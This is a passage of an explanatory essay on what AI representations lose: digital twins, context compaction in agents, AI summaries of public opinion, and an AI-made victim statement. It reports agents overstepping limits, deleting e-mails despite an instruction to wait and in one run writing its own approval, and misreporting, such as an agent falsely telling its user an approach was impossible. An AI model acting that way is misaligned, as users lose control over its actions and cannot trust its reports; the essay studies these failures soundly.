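*Identity from the Outside* (2026), which sets out a framework for testing AI copies of people, points out that Park's score compares recorded answers and does not test whether someone who knows the person would accept the copy in conversation. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) tries this with a version of Alan Turing's imitation game. A judge exchanges text messages with two anonymous players for up to ten minutes. One player is someone the judge knows, and the other pretends to be that person. They discuss a set topic, such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper.

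The game is difficult even without a machine. In ten groups of three people who knew one another well, judges identified the right person in only 17 of 30 rounds.

The researchers then built an impersonator of the paper's lead author. It drew on 434,085 messages from a decade of his conversations, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, received this material along with the old messages most relevant to the current chat. The judges were 20 of the lead author's friends, who did not know an AI was taking part.

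In ten rounds the AI competed against one of these friends, who was also pretending to be the author, and judges chose the AI seven times. In another 20 rounds the AI competed against the author himself, and judges chose the author 13 times. Ten coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3 about a third of the time, and 20 tosses would produce one at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time. The study therefore can't establish that the AI was more convincing than the friends or less convincing than the author.

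The judges' comments are more informative than their scores. The judges recognised the author's style in the AI's messages, but some thought it was exaggerated, with too many emojis and the same catchphrase three times. One friend noticed that it used "let's gooooo" too early in the conversation. Another called it incompetent and got no reply, though the real author would have pushed back. The AI also ignored a reference to New Orleans, where the author and a friend had been to a bachelor party. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scored imitation separately on six abilities and likewise found that models were better at reproducing a person's vocabulary and opinions than at recalling memories.

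The rules limited the role of shared memories. Wellyanto and colleagues set topics partly to prevent questions such as what one player had given another for a birthday, because those would make the game too easy. This suits a test of conversational style, but it excludes much of what friends know about each other. A family that wanted to talk to a simulation of a dead relative might ask mostly about shared memories.

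The archive used to build the impersonator also included messages from or to 2,949 other people who had not explicitly agreed to this use. The researchers removed names and sensitive conversations, and deleted the processed data at the end. The game's scores don't measure any harm to those people.

### What each study counts as success

| Study | What the twin has to do | With no personal information | With the full record |
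|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues, 2026 version | Give exactly the person's answer | 59.3% | 72.8% |
| Peng and colleagues | Track differences between people in new studies | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Kinzinger and Hartmann | Track differences between people within one survey | 0 | up to 0.59 |
| Wellyanto and colleagues | Convince a friend, against the real person | not tested | 7 of 20 rounds |

The original headline figures, 0.85 for Park's twins and 0.20 for Peng's, measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. Peng's twins were also about 75% accurate, and twins can raise Park's ratio considerably by matching answers that most people share.

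The measures don't fully explain the difference, however. Park's best twins, in the 2026 version, agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a generic simulation 64% of the time, while Peng's were closer to the generic model than to the person. Park's twins may have done better because their records were more relevant, as some of the survey answers in the prompt came from the same survey as the test. They also ran on a newer model, but that alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the same model given only demographic facts barely beat guessing the most common answer. Peng and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could help separate these explanations by running newer twins on the same 19 studies.

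If a city wants to estimate how many residents support a rent cap, its language-model twins can get individual residents' answers wrong, provided the errors balance out. The city may not need residents' life stories at all. But if it let twins respond to a consultation on residents' behalf, each twin would need to give the answer its own resident would give. Suppose Maria opposes the cap because she rents out her late mother's flat, and the interviewer never asked about property. A twin based on that interview, which covered her night shifts and bad landlords, would probably support the cap.

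## Assistants that summarise their users' instructions

Maria's twin had to guess her opinion of the rent cap because nobody had asked Maria about property. An assistant usually has its user's instructions, but it may have to continue working from a summary that leaves some of them out.

An AI agent is a language model that can act through tools, for example by reading files or sending e-mails. At each step, software sends the model the session so far, including the user's messages, the model's replies and the results of its actions. The model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). A long job eventually fills the window, and most agents then rely on compaction:

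1. The software notices that the session has reached a set length, often about 90% of the limit.
2. It asks a model, usually the one doing the work, to summarise what has happened.
3. It replaces the history with the summary.
4. The agent continues from the summary.

*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that the model no longer receives anything the summary leaves out. A full transcript may still exist on disk, but the agent will look there only if it detects that something is missing.

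### Ten deleted e-mails

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to suggest which e-mails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until told. The agent started deleting e-mails, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Yue says that the inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that this lost the original instruction. That may not be the whole explanation, because Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to "be proactive" but may have missed some.

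In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment on the incident. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 e-mails. The user asked it to suggest deletions and added, "don't act until I tell you to". When the session passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it into a summary and sent a message such as "Keep going", which didn't authorise any deletions. In one session, the summary left out the user's condition and described the task as deleting promotional and spam e-mails. The agent then deleted ten e-mails without permission.

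The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one five times. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted e-mails in 30 of the 100 sessions afterwards. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions that continued from a summary that had kept the condition, and in 28 of the other 75. The difference is large, but only five summaries kept the condition.

Lack of space probably doesn't explain the loss. The condition is seven words long, and summaries in the paper's other tests ran to several hundred tokens.

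Repeating the condition immediately after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an e-mail. In another, it asked for confirmation while already deleting. Keeping an instruction in the record therefore helps, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it.

### How many constraints survive

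Wang and colleagues call an instruction of this kind a side constraint. It governs how an assistant carries out a task and continues to apply later in the session, but removing it leaves the main goal intact. They distinguish five kinds:

| Kind | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | What the assistant may do | Draft messages, but let me send them |
| Information | What it may reveal or write down | Don't put my phone number in any file |
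| Process | How it reaches an answer | Search the web before answering |
| Preference | Which of several good answers it picks | Use metric units |
| Output | The form of the reply | Use bullet points only |

They wrote three constraints of each kind and tested all 15 in 50 long conversations, giving 750 instances for each compactor in each setting. The settings were everyday chat, work with tools, and long research tasks. The constraint came in the user's first message, and the conversation then ran to about 100,000 tokens.

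One compactor kept only the last five turns of the conversation, and another, LLMLingua-2, deleted words it classified as unimportant. The rest were language models that wrote summaries using one of two prompts. The general prompt, from Anthropic, was to include anything that would help the work continue. The structured prompt, from the agent software Pi, had a section for constraints and preferences. The table shows the share of constraints that survived, as judged by another language model. That model agreed with a human on all 50 cases they both checked.

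| Compactor | Tools | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, general prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, general prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, structured prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
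| GPT-5.4-mini, structured prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The paper's headline figure, that compactors keep 17% of side constraints, is the average of this table, so it depends heavily on which compactors the researchers chose. GPT-5.4-mini averages about 50% and the others about 6%, though GPT-5.4-mini was tested on 300 instances of longer conversations. One of the others keeps only the last five turns, so it could hardly have kept something from the first message.

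The structured prompt raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 26% to 98% on research tasks but lowered it from 28% to 7% in chat. The researchers made each chat, with about 257 user messages, by joining many shorter conversations. They suggest that the distance from the first message and the changes of subject may have made the constraints harder to keep.

Constraints were more likely to survive compaction if the user gave them later. With gpt-oss-120b and the structured prompt in the tool setting, 36% survived when they came in the first message, 57% in the middle and 80% in the last message before compaction. Constraints also survived more often when the user called them important or repeated them, though the benefit of repeating them levelled off by about 30 repetitions.

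The researchers had planted these constraints, so they also tested 126 that people had written in real software requests on GitHub. No compactor kept more than 28.6% of them.

The researchers then tested behaviour by asking a model to choose between two replies, only one of which obeyed the constraint. Working from the compacted record, it chose correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% when the conversation had never contained the constraint. With the full history, including the constraint, it was right only 59% to 71% of the time. Adding the constraint after the summary raised accuracy to about 96%. Much of the failure therefore came from the length of the conversation rather than from compaction.

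In long conversations, models may follow prohibitions less reliably than requirements. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested models on a policy containing both, in conversations that were not compacted. One model, Mistral Large 3, always included a required incident number, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at the fifth turn to 33% at the sixteenth. Two of the other three models with comparable data showed the same pattern, and the third almost never broke a rule. Each reply containing the incident number may reinforce that requirement, while a reply without bullet points contains no reminder of the ban. All the rules concerned formatting, so models might follow more serious prohibitions more consistently.

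### Why task scores miss the loss

Compaction can leave an agent's test results almost unchanged. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce research papers, rebuild existing programs and train small language models, jobs that could take hours. The researchers varied how much text could accumulate before compaction, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens.

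GPT-5.4 compacted its work about 15 times per run at the lowest token setting and twice at the highest, but its scores were similar at both. Claude Opus 4.6 also scored similarly across settings. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, did worse at the lowest setting, scoring 0.38 on reproducing papers, compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. The results for training models varied too much to support a conclusion.

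The program-building task came with three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary prompt included an explicit request for constraints that should persist. Once a rule was missing from a summary, the model had nothing to copy it from when writing the next one. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.7 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.5.

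Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between programmers and coding agents. A language model found 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a second check showed that the next summary kept 81% of them. The losses were uneven:

- descriptions of what to build: 6.2% lost
- instructions about how to work: 35.9% lost
- instructions about what to leave alone: 36.8% lost

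The last two kinds of instruction were about six times as likely to disappear as the first. A judge from another company found more losses overall (24.5% rather than 19%), but again found far fewer among descriptions of what to build.

Suppose a user asks an agent to build a booking website with prices in euros, to leave the payments file unchanged, and to ask before publishing anything. After compaction, the agent can still see from the code that prices are in euros. But the payments file looks like any other file, and nothing in the code shows that the agent was supposed to ask before publishing, because those two restrictions exist only in the conversation.

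Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and that constraints are "not necessarily needed to continue, only to continue correctly". A task score works like a distortion measure that ignores broken constraints. When the researchers gave a score of zero to any run that broke a constraint, average scores fell from 0.03 below the average for the task with no compactions to 0.28 below it with 32 or more. The ordinary scores stayed roughly level. However, runs with more compactions were also longer, so agents had more time to break a constraint.

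### When a missing rule does harm

The two studies seem to disagree about the harm. In the inbox experiment, agents often did what the user had forbidden once the condition had disappeared. Salle and colleagues looked for the same effect in program-building and found little sign of it. Agents broke a rule in 23 of the 3,940 cases where the latest summary had omitted it (0.6%) and in 3 of the 1,040 where the summary had kept it (0.3%). In the programmers' sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 omitted constraints that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19%). Violations were more frequent after omission in both settings, but either difference could be due to chance.

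Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. An agent sorting through unwanted e-mail could delete some at any point, and only the user's condition required it to wait. In the programmers' sessions, half the omitted constraints never became relevant again. For example, an agent that forgets a ban on changing the payments file may have no reason to open it.

The program-building test was also unlikely to detect an effect. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules in 12 runs, but in 10 of them it did so before any compaction, so compaction didn't cause those violations. The GPT models omitted rules from nearly every summary, which left few summaries with the rules intact for comparison. The result therefore doesn't show that omitting a rule is harmless.

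The studies also found very different survival rates for constraints, 17% and 81%. Part of the gap comes from what they counted. Over a third of the constraints in the programmers' sessions described what to build, whereas side constraints by definition exclude the goal. But about 64% of the instructions in those sessions on how to work and what to leave alone also survived, so the definition doesn't explain the whole gap. Salle and colleagues point out that the earlier study mostly used open-weight models (ones anyone can download) with smaller context windows. The programmers' constraints also concerned the work in progress, whereas a planted rule about metric units may have been unrelated to the conversation around it.

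### Keeping the user's words

Wang and colleagues tried storing constraints separately from the summary. A small model checks each user message for instructions that would still apply several turns later, even if the subject changed. When it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to a list, with a short quotation as evidence. The software attaches the list to every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints, and the share of replies that followed the constraints rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. In the chat setting, the list preserved 90% of the constraints, while adding a request for constraints to the general prompt preserved less than 40%.

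The paper describes how the model adds constraints and skips duplicates, but not how it removes a constraint that the user withdraws. If Yue had eventually said "go ahead", the list might still have included the instruction to wait.

Ordinary summaries can keep an approval but lose its withdrawal. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) describes a task in which a manager approved a change and withdrew the approval two steps later. The summary still presented the change as approved, and the agent made it in two of four runs. Such errors were rare in tests of two small models on invented office and coding tasks. False approvals appeared in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's, and 1.2% and 2.4% contained a restriction that nobody had imposed.

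Keeping all of the user's messages word for word would preserve both the instruction and its withdrawal, in order. OpenAI's compaction service does something like this. According to Vercel's *OpenAI Responses Compaction with AI Gateway*, it returns the user's messages followed by a single item that stands for everything else. OpenAI's developer guide says this item is not meant for people to read. If a user had answered "yes, do it that way" to the agent's proposal, the answer would survive in plain text, but the user couldn't check the record of the proposal.

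The agent's own words can matter too. In a coding session described in *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026), the agent had worked out how to do exactly what its user wanted, but compaction came before it had built anything. It then built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the original approach was impossible. The researchers restarted the session from just before the compaction, 35 times with each of three methods. The agent kept to its plan in 13 runs with an ordinary summary, 12 with a method that kept mainly the recent part of the session, and 24 with Woolford's own method, which keeps everything the user and agent said to each other and tells the agent what is missing. Without compaction, it kept to the plan in all 15 runs.

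In the summaries, an open question had become a finding that the approach wouldn't work, and some agents then wrote that they had confirmed this themselves. This evidence comes from only one session, although a second model also did better with the word-for-word record. In an earlier study, Woolford's method lost much of its advantage in retaining facts when a stronger model did the work.

Users can also put a rule in a file, which gives it the same protection as a goal. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reloads a project's main instruction file after compaction. Anthropic recommends in its documentation that users put rules that must persist in this file, because Claude Code summarises rules attached to particular folders along with the rest of the conversation. Users can also tell Claude Code what to focus on in a summary, instead of accepting what the automatic process "guesses is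 important".

Even then, Anthropic says Claude treats the file as "context, not enforced configuration". To block an action regardless of what the model decides, the company recommends a hook, a small program that runs before the agent uses a tool and can stop it. The inbox experiment had no such barrier, so the delete command worked as soon as the agent used it. If the software had required the user to approve each deletion, the ten e-mails would have stayed in the inbox even without the instruction in the summary.

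## Summaries of what a public thinks

Readers of a summary of public opinion usually haven't seen most of the comments behind it, so they may not notice what it leaves out. A user is more likely to notice when an assistant forgets an instruction, because the user knows what the instruction was.

Suppose a council asks residents what to do about a busy street and receives 4,000 comments. Councillors can't discuss them all, so someone has to reduce them to a page of text or a short list of statements. Facilitators have often done this by hand. On Polis, an online platform that Taiwan has used for national policy, participants submit statements and vote on one another's, and software picks out a few that capture the main viewpoints. A language model can also read the comments and write a summary. Each method produces a lossy record of what residents think, and the council may act on it.

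### Opinions that summaries cover less well

Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, collected 3,000 written opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions about subjects such as tipping, tariffs and refugees. Five language models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then each wrote their own view on one question and rated, from 1 to 5, how well a summary reflected it.

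The researchers trained a small language model on these ratings to judge summaries. Given one opinion and one summary, it gives a representativeness score between 0 and 1. Its scores correlated at about 0.5 with people's ratings. This was better than general-purpose models, but any single score still has a lot of error. The researchers used the judge to compare summaries by 18 models.

To test how well summaries represented minority views, Zhu and colleagues gathered 1,000 more opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether their view differed from that of most Americans. The summaries represented those who said yes less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and by about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual wording or arguments, whether or not the writers thought their views were unusual. Across all ten questions,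 these opinions scored about 0.036 lower than the rest, and the gap appeared with every model. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed by only about 0.001.

The gap is consistent but small. One step on the five-point rating scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the average gap is less than a third of a step. But an average can hide a severe loss for a few people, as it did in the housing register.

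The two ways of identifying minorities also picked out different people, with an overlap of less than 10%. One person who felt out of step had written, like many others, that it was too early to tell what tariffs would do. Another person, who used AI for help with brewing kombucha, had an unusual opinion but did not feel part of a minority. A page on how AI has changed American life can reasonably leave out kombucha. The score counts that omission the same as the loss of a view shared by a tenth of the public, so it can't show which losses matter.

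Giving the models more opinions to read did not solve the problem. Their scores improved as the number rose from 10 to about 100, then levelled off.

### Simulated members of the public

A council could ask a language model to answer as different kinds of resident instead of consulting real ones. Unlike digital twins, these simulated respondents do not represent specific individuals, but they can still misrepresent a group.

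Li, Li and Qiu (2025), in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, used GPT-4 and three sizes of Llama 3.1 to simulate 395 kinds of American, described by sex, race, education and religion. ("Das Man" is the philosopher Martin Heidegger's term for the anonymous crowd.) They asked each simulated respondent two questions from a 2020 election survey, about abortion and unauthorised immigrants, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer.

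In the real survey, more than 95% of respondents gave the same answer about abortion in 40% of the subgroups. The figure was 80% for GPT-4 and the largest Llama model. On immigration, it was 30% for the survey and close to 100% for three of the four models. The true difference may be larger, because the survey had only about 16 people per subgroup on average, and a subgroup with one respondent is always unanimous.

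Li and colleagues suggest that models exaggerate the dominant view because developers train them to make accurate predictions. If 60% of a group favour closing the street and 40% oppose it, a model that always answers "close it" will match a randomly chosen member 60% of the time. A model that gives each answer in its true proportion will match only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). A model scored on individual matches therefore does better by leaving out the 40%. The researchers didn't train models in different ways to test this, and the models they used are now old, but the arithmetic applies to any model scored this way.

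The simulated public's main answer also changed when the descriptions became more detailed, which would not happen in a real survey, where the subgroups add up to the total. When GPT-4 was given only a respondent's sex, its main answer was that abortion should always be a woman's choice. When race, education and religion were added, its main answer was that the law should permit abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life.

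### A guarantee for large groups

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a method that, unlike these, limits what a summary may lose. A language model writes new statements and predicts who would agree with them, and a voting rule uses the predictions to choose a short list, called a slate. If the model does both tasks perfectly, there is a mathematical guarantee about who the slate will represent.

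The guarantee builds on justified representation, which Aziz and colleagues defined in 2017 for electing committees. Suppose a slate of k statements represents n people. Justified representation requires that, in any group of at least n/k people who all approve of the same statement, at least one person approves of a statement on the slate.

With 100 residents and five statements, n/k is 20. Suppose the residents have these views about the street, and nobody approves of a statement that expresses another group's view:

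- 60 want to close it to cars
- 20 want to leave it as it is
- 12 want more parking for disabled people
- 8 want various other things

Justified representation rules out a slate that represents none of the 20 people who want no change, but it allows one that leaves out the 12 who want parking, because their group is too small to be entitled to representation.

This approach avoids one difficulty with worst-group error, since nobody has to name the groups beforehand. Any 20 people count as a group if they would all approve of the same statement.

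But this protection is limited, because only one member of the group has to approve of a statement on the slate. Suppose one of the 20 residents who want no change also likes a statement about planting trees. If that statement is on the slate, the slate can satisfy justified representation without including the residents' shared view, and the other 19 may approve of nothing on it.

Justified representation also allows a slate to badly misrepresent how common each view is. The council's slate could contain one statement for closing the street and four different arguments for keeping it open. Both large groups would have a statement they approve of, but a councillor would probably conclude that most residents opposed the closure.

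### Equal numbers behind each statement

Fish and colleagues therefore introduced balanced justified representation, which assigns every person to one statement and gives each statement an equal share of the people, up to rounding. It also replaces yes-or-no approval with ratings. Let uᵢ(α) be how well statement α captures person i's view, and let ω(i) be the statement assigned to that person. A slate is balanced and justified if some such assignment leaves no group S, statement α and rating level θ for which all of the following are true:

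|S| ≥ n/k,

uᵢ(α) ≥ θ for everyone in S,

uᵢ(ω(i)) < θ for everyone in S.

This means, for example, that no group of 20 residents would all rate a statement α at least "very well" when each of them has been assigned a statement they rate lower. α can be any statement that someone could write, even if no one has.

The slate with four arguments against closing the street fails this test. Only 20 of the 60 people who favour closure can be assigned to the one statement that supports it, and the other 40 form a group with a valid complaint. A second statement in favour would still leave 20 with a complaint, so the slate needs three, plus one for the 20 people who want no change. The fifth place is free, but the 12 people who want parking have no claim to it.

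The procedure for choosing a slate is short. For 100 people and five statements, it works like this:

1. Among the people who remain, find the statement whose 20th-highest rating is as high as possible.
2. Add the statement to the slate.
3. Assign it to the 20 people who rate it highest, and remove them.
4. Repeat until there are five statements.

To see why this works, suppose that 20 people would all rate some statement at least θ, but each was assigned a statement they rate below θ. When the procedure removed the first of them, all 20 were still present, so a statement with 20 ratings of at least θ was available. The procedure must have chosen a statement at least as good by that standard, so everyone it removed in that round rated their statement at least θ. That includes the first member of the group, which contradicts the assumption, so no such group can exist.

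In the street example, the first four rounds would produce three statements for closure and one against, leaving the 12 people who want parking and the 8 who want other things. The procedure then looks for the statement that makes the least satisfied of these 20 people as satisfied as possible. That statement could easily be a vague one about making the street better for everyone, with no mention of parking.

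### The abortion pilot

No computer can search every possible sentence, so Fish and colleagues had to approximate the first step. They found that GPT-4o was good at writing a statement for a given set of people but poor at deciding which people could agree. They therefore used a separate clustering method to group participants with similar views, had GPT-4o write a statement for each of several groups, and kept the statement with the best predicted ratings.

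In August 2024, 100 Americans answered open questions about abortion, and the procedure turned their answers into five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed them, and the fifth expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access in cases of special hardship. A second group of 100 Americans then rated the statements on a seven-step scale from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". They also rated five that GPT-4o had written when the researchers simply gave it all the answers and asked for a set of statements.

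| | The procedure's slate | GPT-4o asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned statement captures view "exceptionally" | 54 people | 50 people |
| "Excellently" | 30 people | 28 people |
| Less than "well" | 1 person | 3 people |
| Largest group with a shared complaint | 5 people | 9 people |

The procedure did well, with 84 of 100 people in the top two categories, but so did the much simpler method, with 78. The researchers also assigned people to statements after seeing the ratings, to get the highest average possible with 20 people per statement. This fits the definition, which only requires that a good assignment exists, but it makes both slates look as good as they can.

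The last row of the table shows how close each slate came to breaking the guarantee when compared with the other slate's statements. Five people said a statement calling for abortion to be a crime in all cases captured their view exceptionally well, and they rated their assigned statement lower. The statement they preferred was on GPT-4o's slate but not on the procedure's. A group needs 20 members to have a claim, so the procedure's slate could leave out their position and still satisfy the guarantee.

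An earlier pilot, with hundreds of participants, had produced five statements about how far chatbots should adapt to their users.

### Statements of different lengths

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a word limit for the whole slate, so a group needs more members to claim a longer statement. If B is the word limit, n is the number of participants and c(α) is the length of statement α, the group needs at least c(α) × n/B members, rounded up.

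With 100 residents and a limit of 100 words, a 20-word statement needs 20 supporters and a 12-word statement needs 12. The residents who want parking therefore have a claim if they all agree on something like "Add parking spaces for disabled people near the shops and the clinic" (12 words). The change helps small groups with simple demands more than small groups whose positions need careful explanation, because longer statements require more supporters.

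The new procedure starts at the highest rating level and looks for a very short statement with enough supporters at that level. If it finds one, it adds it and removes as many of its supporters as its length accounts for. Otherwise it allows more words, and if no length works, it accepts a lower rating and starts again with short statements. The number of statements depends on the opinions, so Boehmer and colleagues no longer require the user to choose it.

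The length given to a view is also supposed to show how common it is. Boehmer and colleagues give an example in which nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite. A slate with one short statement for each side would represent everybody but make the two sides look equally popular. Under the balanced rule, statements of the majority view would take up nine tenths of the words.

The 2025 version also gives a weaker guarantee that holds when the language model misjudges ratings or misses the statement with the most support. A group may then need to be larger than its share, and to prefer its own statement by a wider margin, before it has a claim. If the errors raised the required size by half, a 20-word statement would need 30 supporters instead of 20. The guarantee weakens gradually as the errors grow, and the smallest protected groups lose protection first.

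Boehmer and colleagues tested the procedure with GPT-4o on drug reviews and on suggestions for improving a city. It produced more satisfactory and more proportional slates than four simpler methods on all four datasets.

### Whether a model can predict agreement

Both procedures depend on predicting how people would rate a statement they have never seen. Fish and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o each participant's written answers about abortion and ratings of four example statements, and asking it to predict their rating of a fifth. The predictions were off by an average of 0.93 steps on the seven-step scale. When two real ratings differed, GPT-4o put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did almost as well (83.3%) when comparing two people's ratings of the same statement, so its accuracy didn't come only from differences in how popular the statements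 were.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that models predict people's preferences poorly, especially on contested topics, where such predictions would be most useful. In 1,320 simulated discussions, groups of five AI agents started with about a third of the diversity of views found in human citizens' assemblies. Flechtner also cites a study by Kreia Umbelino and Veri that compared 54 language models with 526 participants in such assemblies. The models' answers fitted the pattern linking people's values to their policy choices less well than the participants' own answers did.

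This evidence is indirect. The agents in most of these discussions were not imitating particular people, and the 54 models had no information about the individuals they were compared with. In the abortion study, GPT-4o had several hundred words from many of the participants, along with their ratings of similar statements. Abortion is also among the most contested topics. The abortion study is stronger evidence than Flechtner's on the narrow question of whether a model can predict ratings from such detailed answers.

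The direct test did not measure how well GPT-4o predicted the participants' ratings of the statements chosen for the slate, because it used five example statements that GPT-4o had written before seeing any answers. The procedure chooses from many candidates the one with the best predicted ratings, which favours candidates whose ratings the model has overestimated. The participants never saw the chosen statements, which a different group rated. The pilot therefore showed that the slate suited Americans in general, but not that GPT-4o had predicted the participants' ratings correctly.

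Overestimating agreement can be especially harmful in this procedure. Suppose the model predicts that a wheelchair user who wants parking will be happy with a popular statement about closing the street. The procedure assigns that person to the statement, counts them as satisfied, and leaves them out of every later round. If the model exaggerates agreement with the dominant view, as Li's simulated respondents did, this could happen to many members of a minority and make the group look too small to have a claim.

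Fish and colleagues suggest a safeguard for important decisions called "trust, but verify". Participants would vote on the finished slate and on statements written by other participants. The organisers would adopt the slate only if no participant's statement revealed a group with a valid complaint. This test would rely on people's actual views, but it could find only complaints that someone had written down.

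### How small a group may be dropped

Even perfect predictions would leave the size threshold, which follows directly from the number of statements. For 100 people, it works out as follows:

| Statements on the slate | Smallest group with a claim |
|---|---|
| 5 | 20 |
| 8 | 13 |
| 9 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 |
| 34 | 3 |

The residents who want parking gain a claim to a statement when the council asks for nine statements instead of eight. Three residents who need step-free access would gain one only if the council asked for at least 34. A council might choose five statements because that many fit on a slide, without realising that this allows up to 19 people with a shared view to be left out.

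The rule counts people without weighing how much is at stake for them. Twenty residents who mildly prefer green benches have a claim, while 12 who can't reach the clinic without somewhere to park do not. A council could add a separate rule for urgent needs, but somebody would have to define those needs, which would bring back the problem of naming groups in advance.

The threshold also depends on whom the council consults. If it consulted only the 50 people who live on the street, the 12 residents would make up 24% and have a claim to one of five statements, but they would have no such claim if it consulted the whole town.

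Justified representation prevents a summary from dropping a large minority with a common view. But many of the unusual opinions that Zhu's team found would have no protection under either version of the rule, because the people who wrote them don't form a large group that could agree on one statement.

### Choosing from what people wrote

A council can avoid machine-written statements by selecting a few of the residents' own. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares several ways of doing this, using Americans' opinions about protests. One method chose the statements with the most approval. Another, called bridging, scored each statement by its approval in the political group that liked it least, then chose those with the highest scores. A diversity method tried to cover as many kinds of opinion as possible, and others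 approximated justified representation and its balanced version. The researchers also designed a method that combined balance with diversity.

No method was best on every measure. On the more divisive questions, at least 20% of participants approved of none of five randomly chosen statements. Choosing the most popular statements did no better, and sometimes worse, because the same people tended to approve of several similar statements. When very few statements were chosen, the methods based on justified representation left out far fewer people, and the combined method usually did best with two or three statements. With somewhat more statements, the diversity method could do better than justified representation, although it offers no guarantee. Bridging found the statements with the broadest appeal but required data on participants' political leanings.

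Selecting comments keeps people's own words, so a reader can trace each statement to its author. But it also limits what a group can ask for. Twenty residents might each mention the clinic in a comment that also contains something the others reject. No comment would then have the approval of all 20, so they would have no claim under the rule, even though a language model could write a sentence they would all accept.

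Selection doesn't remove the need for prediction either. Participants had voted on only a few of one another's statements, so Remesh, the platform that collected the data, used a model to predict the missing votes. Hafid and colleagues found similar patterns in a British dataset with complete votes, but each group in that dataset had only five people and five statements.

The researchers measured diversity partly to catch unusual opinions that the representation rules might miss, but they compared statements by who had approved of them, not by what they were about. Suppose only one of 100 residents approves of a complaint about a kerb that wheelchairs can't cross, and only one other resident approves of a complaint about pigeons. Only two of the 100 residents voted differently on the two complaints, so the measure treats the complaints as nearly identical, and a slate that includes the pigeon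 complaint appears to cover the kerb complaint too.

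## A dead man's statement made with AI for an Arizona court

People can also use AI to attribute words to someone who never said them. On 1 May 2025, an Arizona judge watched a video made with AI in which a dead man appeared to speak words his sister had written. The judge called it genuine. In September 2026, an appeals court threw out the defendant's sentence because of the video.

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old Army veteran, at a red light in Chandler, Arizona, in November 2021. The first jury's guilty verdicts were overturned because prosecutors had withheld text messages from Pelkey's phone. A second jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter in 2025. Before a judge sentences a defendant, the victim's relatives can make a victim impact statement describing how the crime has affected them.

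### What came from Pelkey and what others supplied

Kim (2025), in *After an Arizona man was shot*, reports that Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, gathered 48 statements from people who had known him but got stuck writing her own. She had not forgiven Horcasitas but felt sure her brother would have, so she wrote a script in his voice. Her husband, Tim, and their business partner, Scott Yentzer, made it into a video within a few days.

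They had no long, clear recording of Pelkey's voice and no photograph of him looking straight at the camera. They used several AI tools, a video of him about four and a half minutes long, and the photograph from his funeral.

| Part of the video | What came from Pelkey | What others supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Face | The funeral photograph | Movement, a trimmed beard, and a hat without the sunglasses that had been on it |
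| Voice | Recorded speech | The sound of sentences he never spoke |
| Laugh | Clips with a lot of background noise | A recreated laugh, and the choice of where to put it |
| Embedded footage | Real recordings of him | The choice of clips |
| Script | Nothing recorded | Every word, written by Wales |

Although someone could measure how closely the artificial voice matched Pelkey's real one, nobody could measure the distortion in the content of the speech, because Pelkey never made a statement to his killer to compare it with. With a digital twin of a living person, researchers can check an answer by asking that person the same question.

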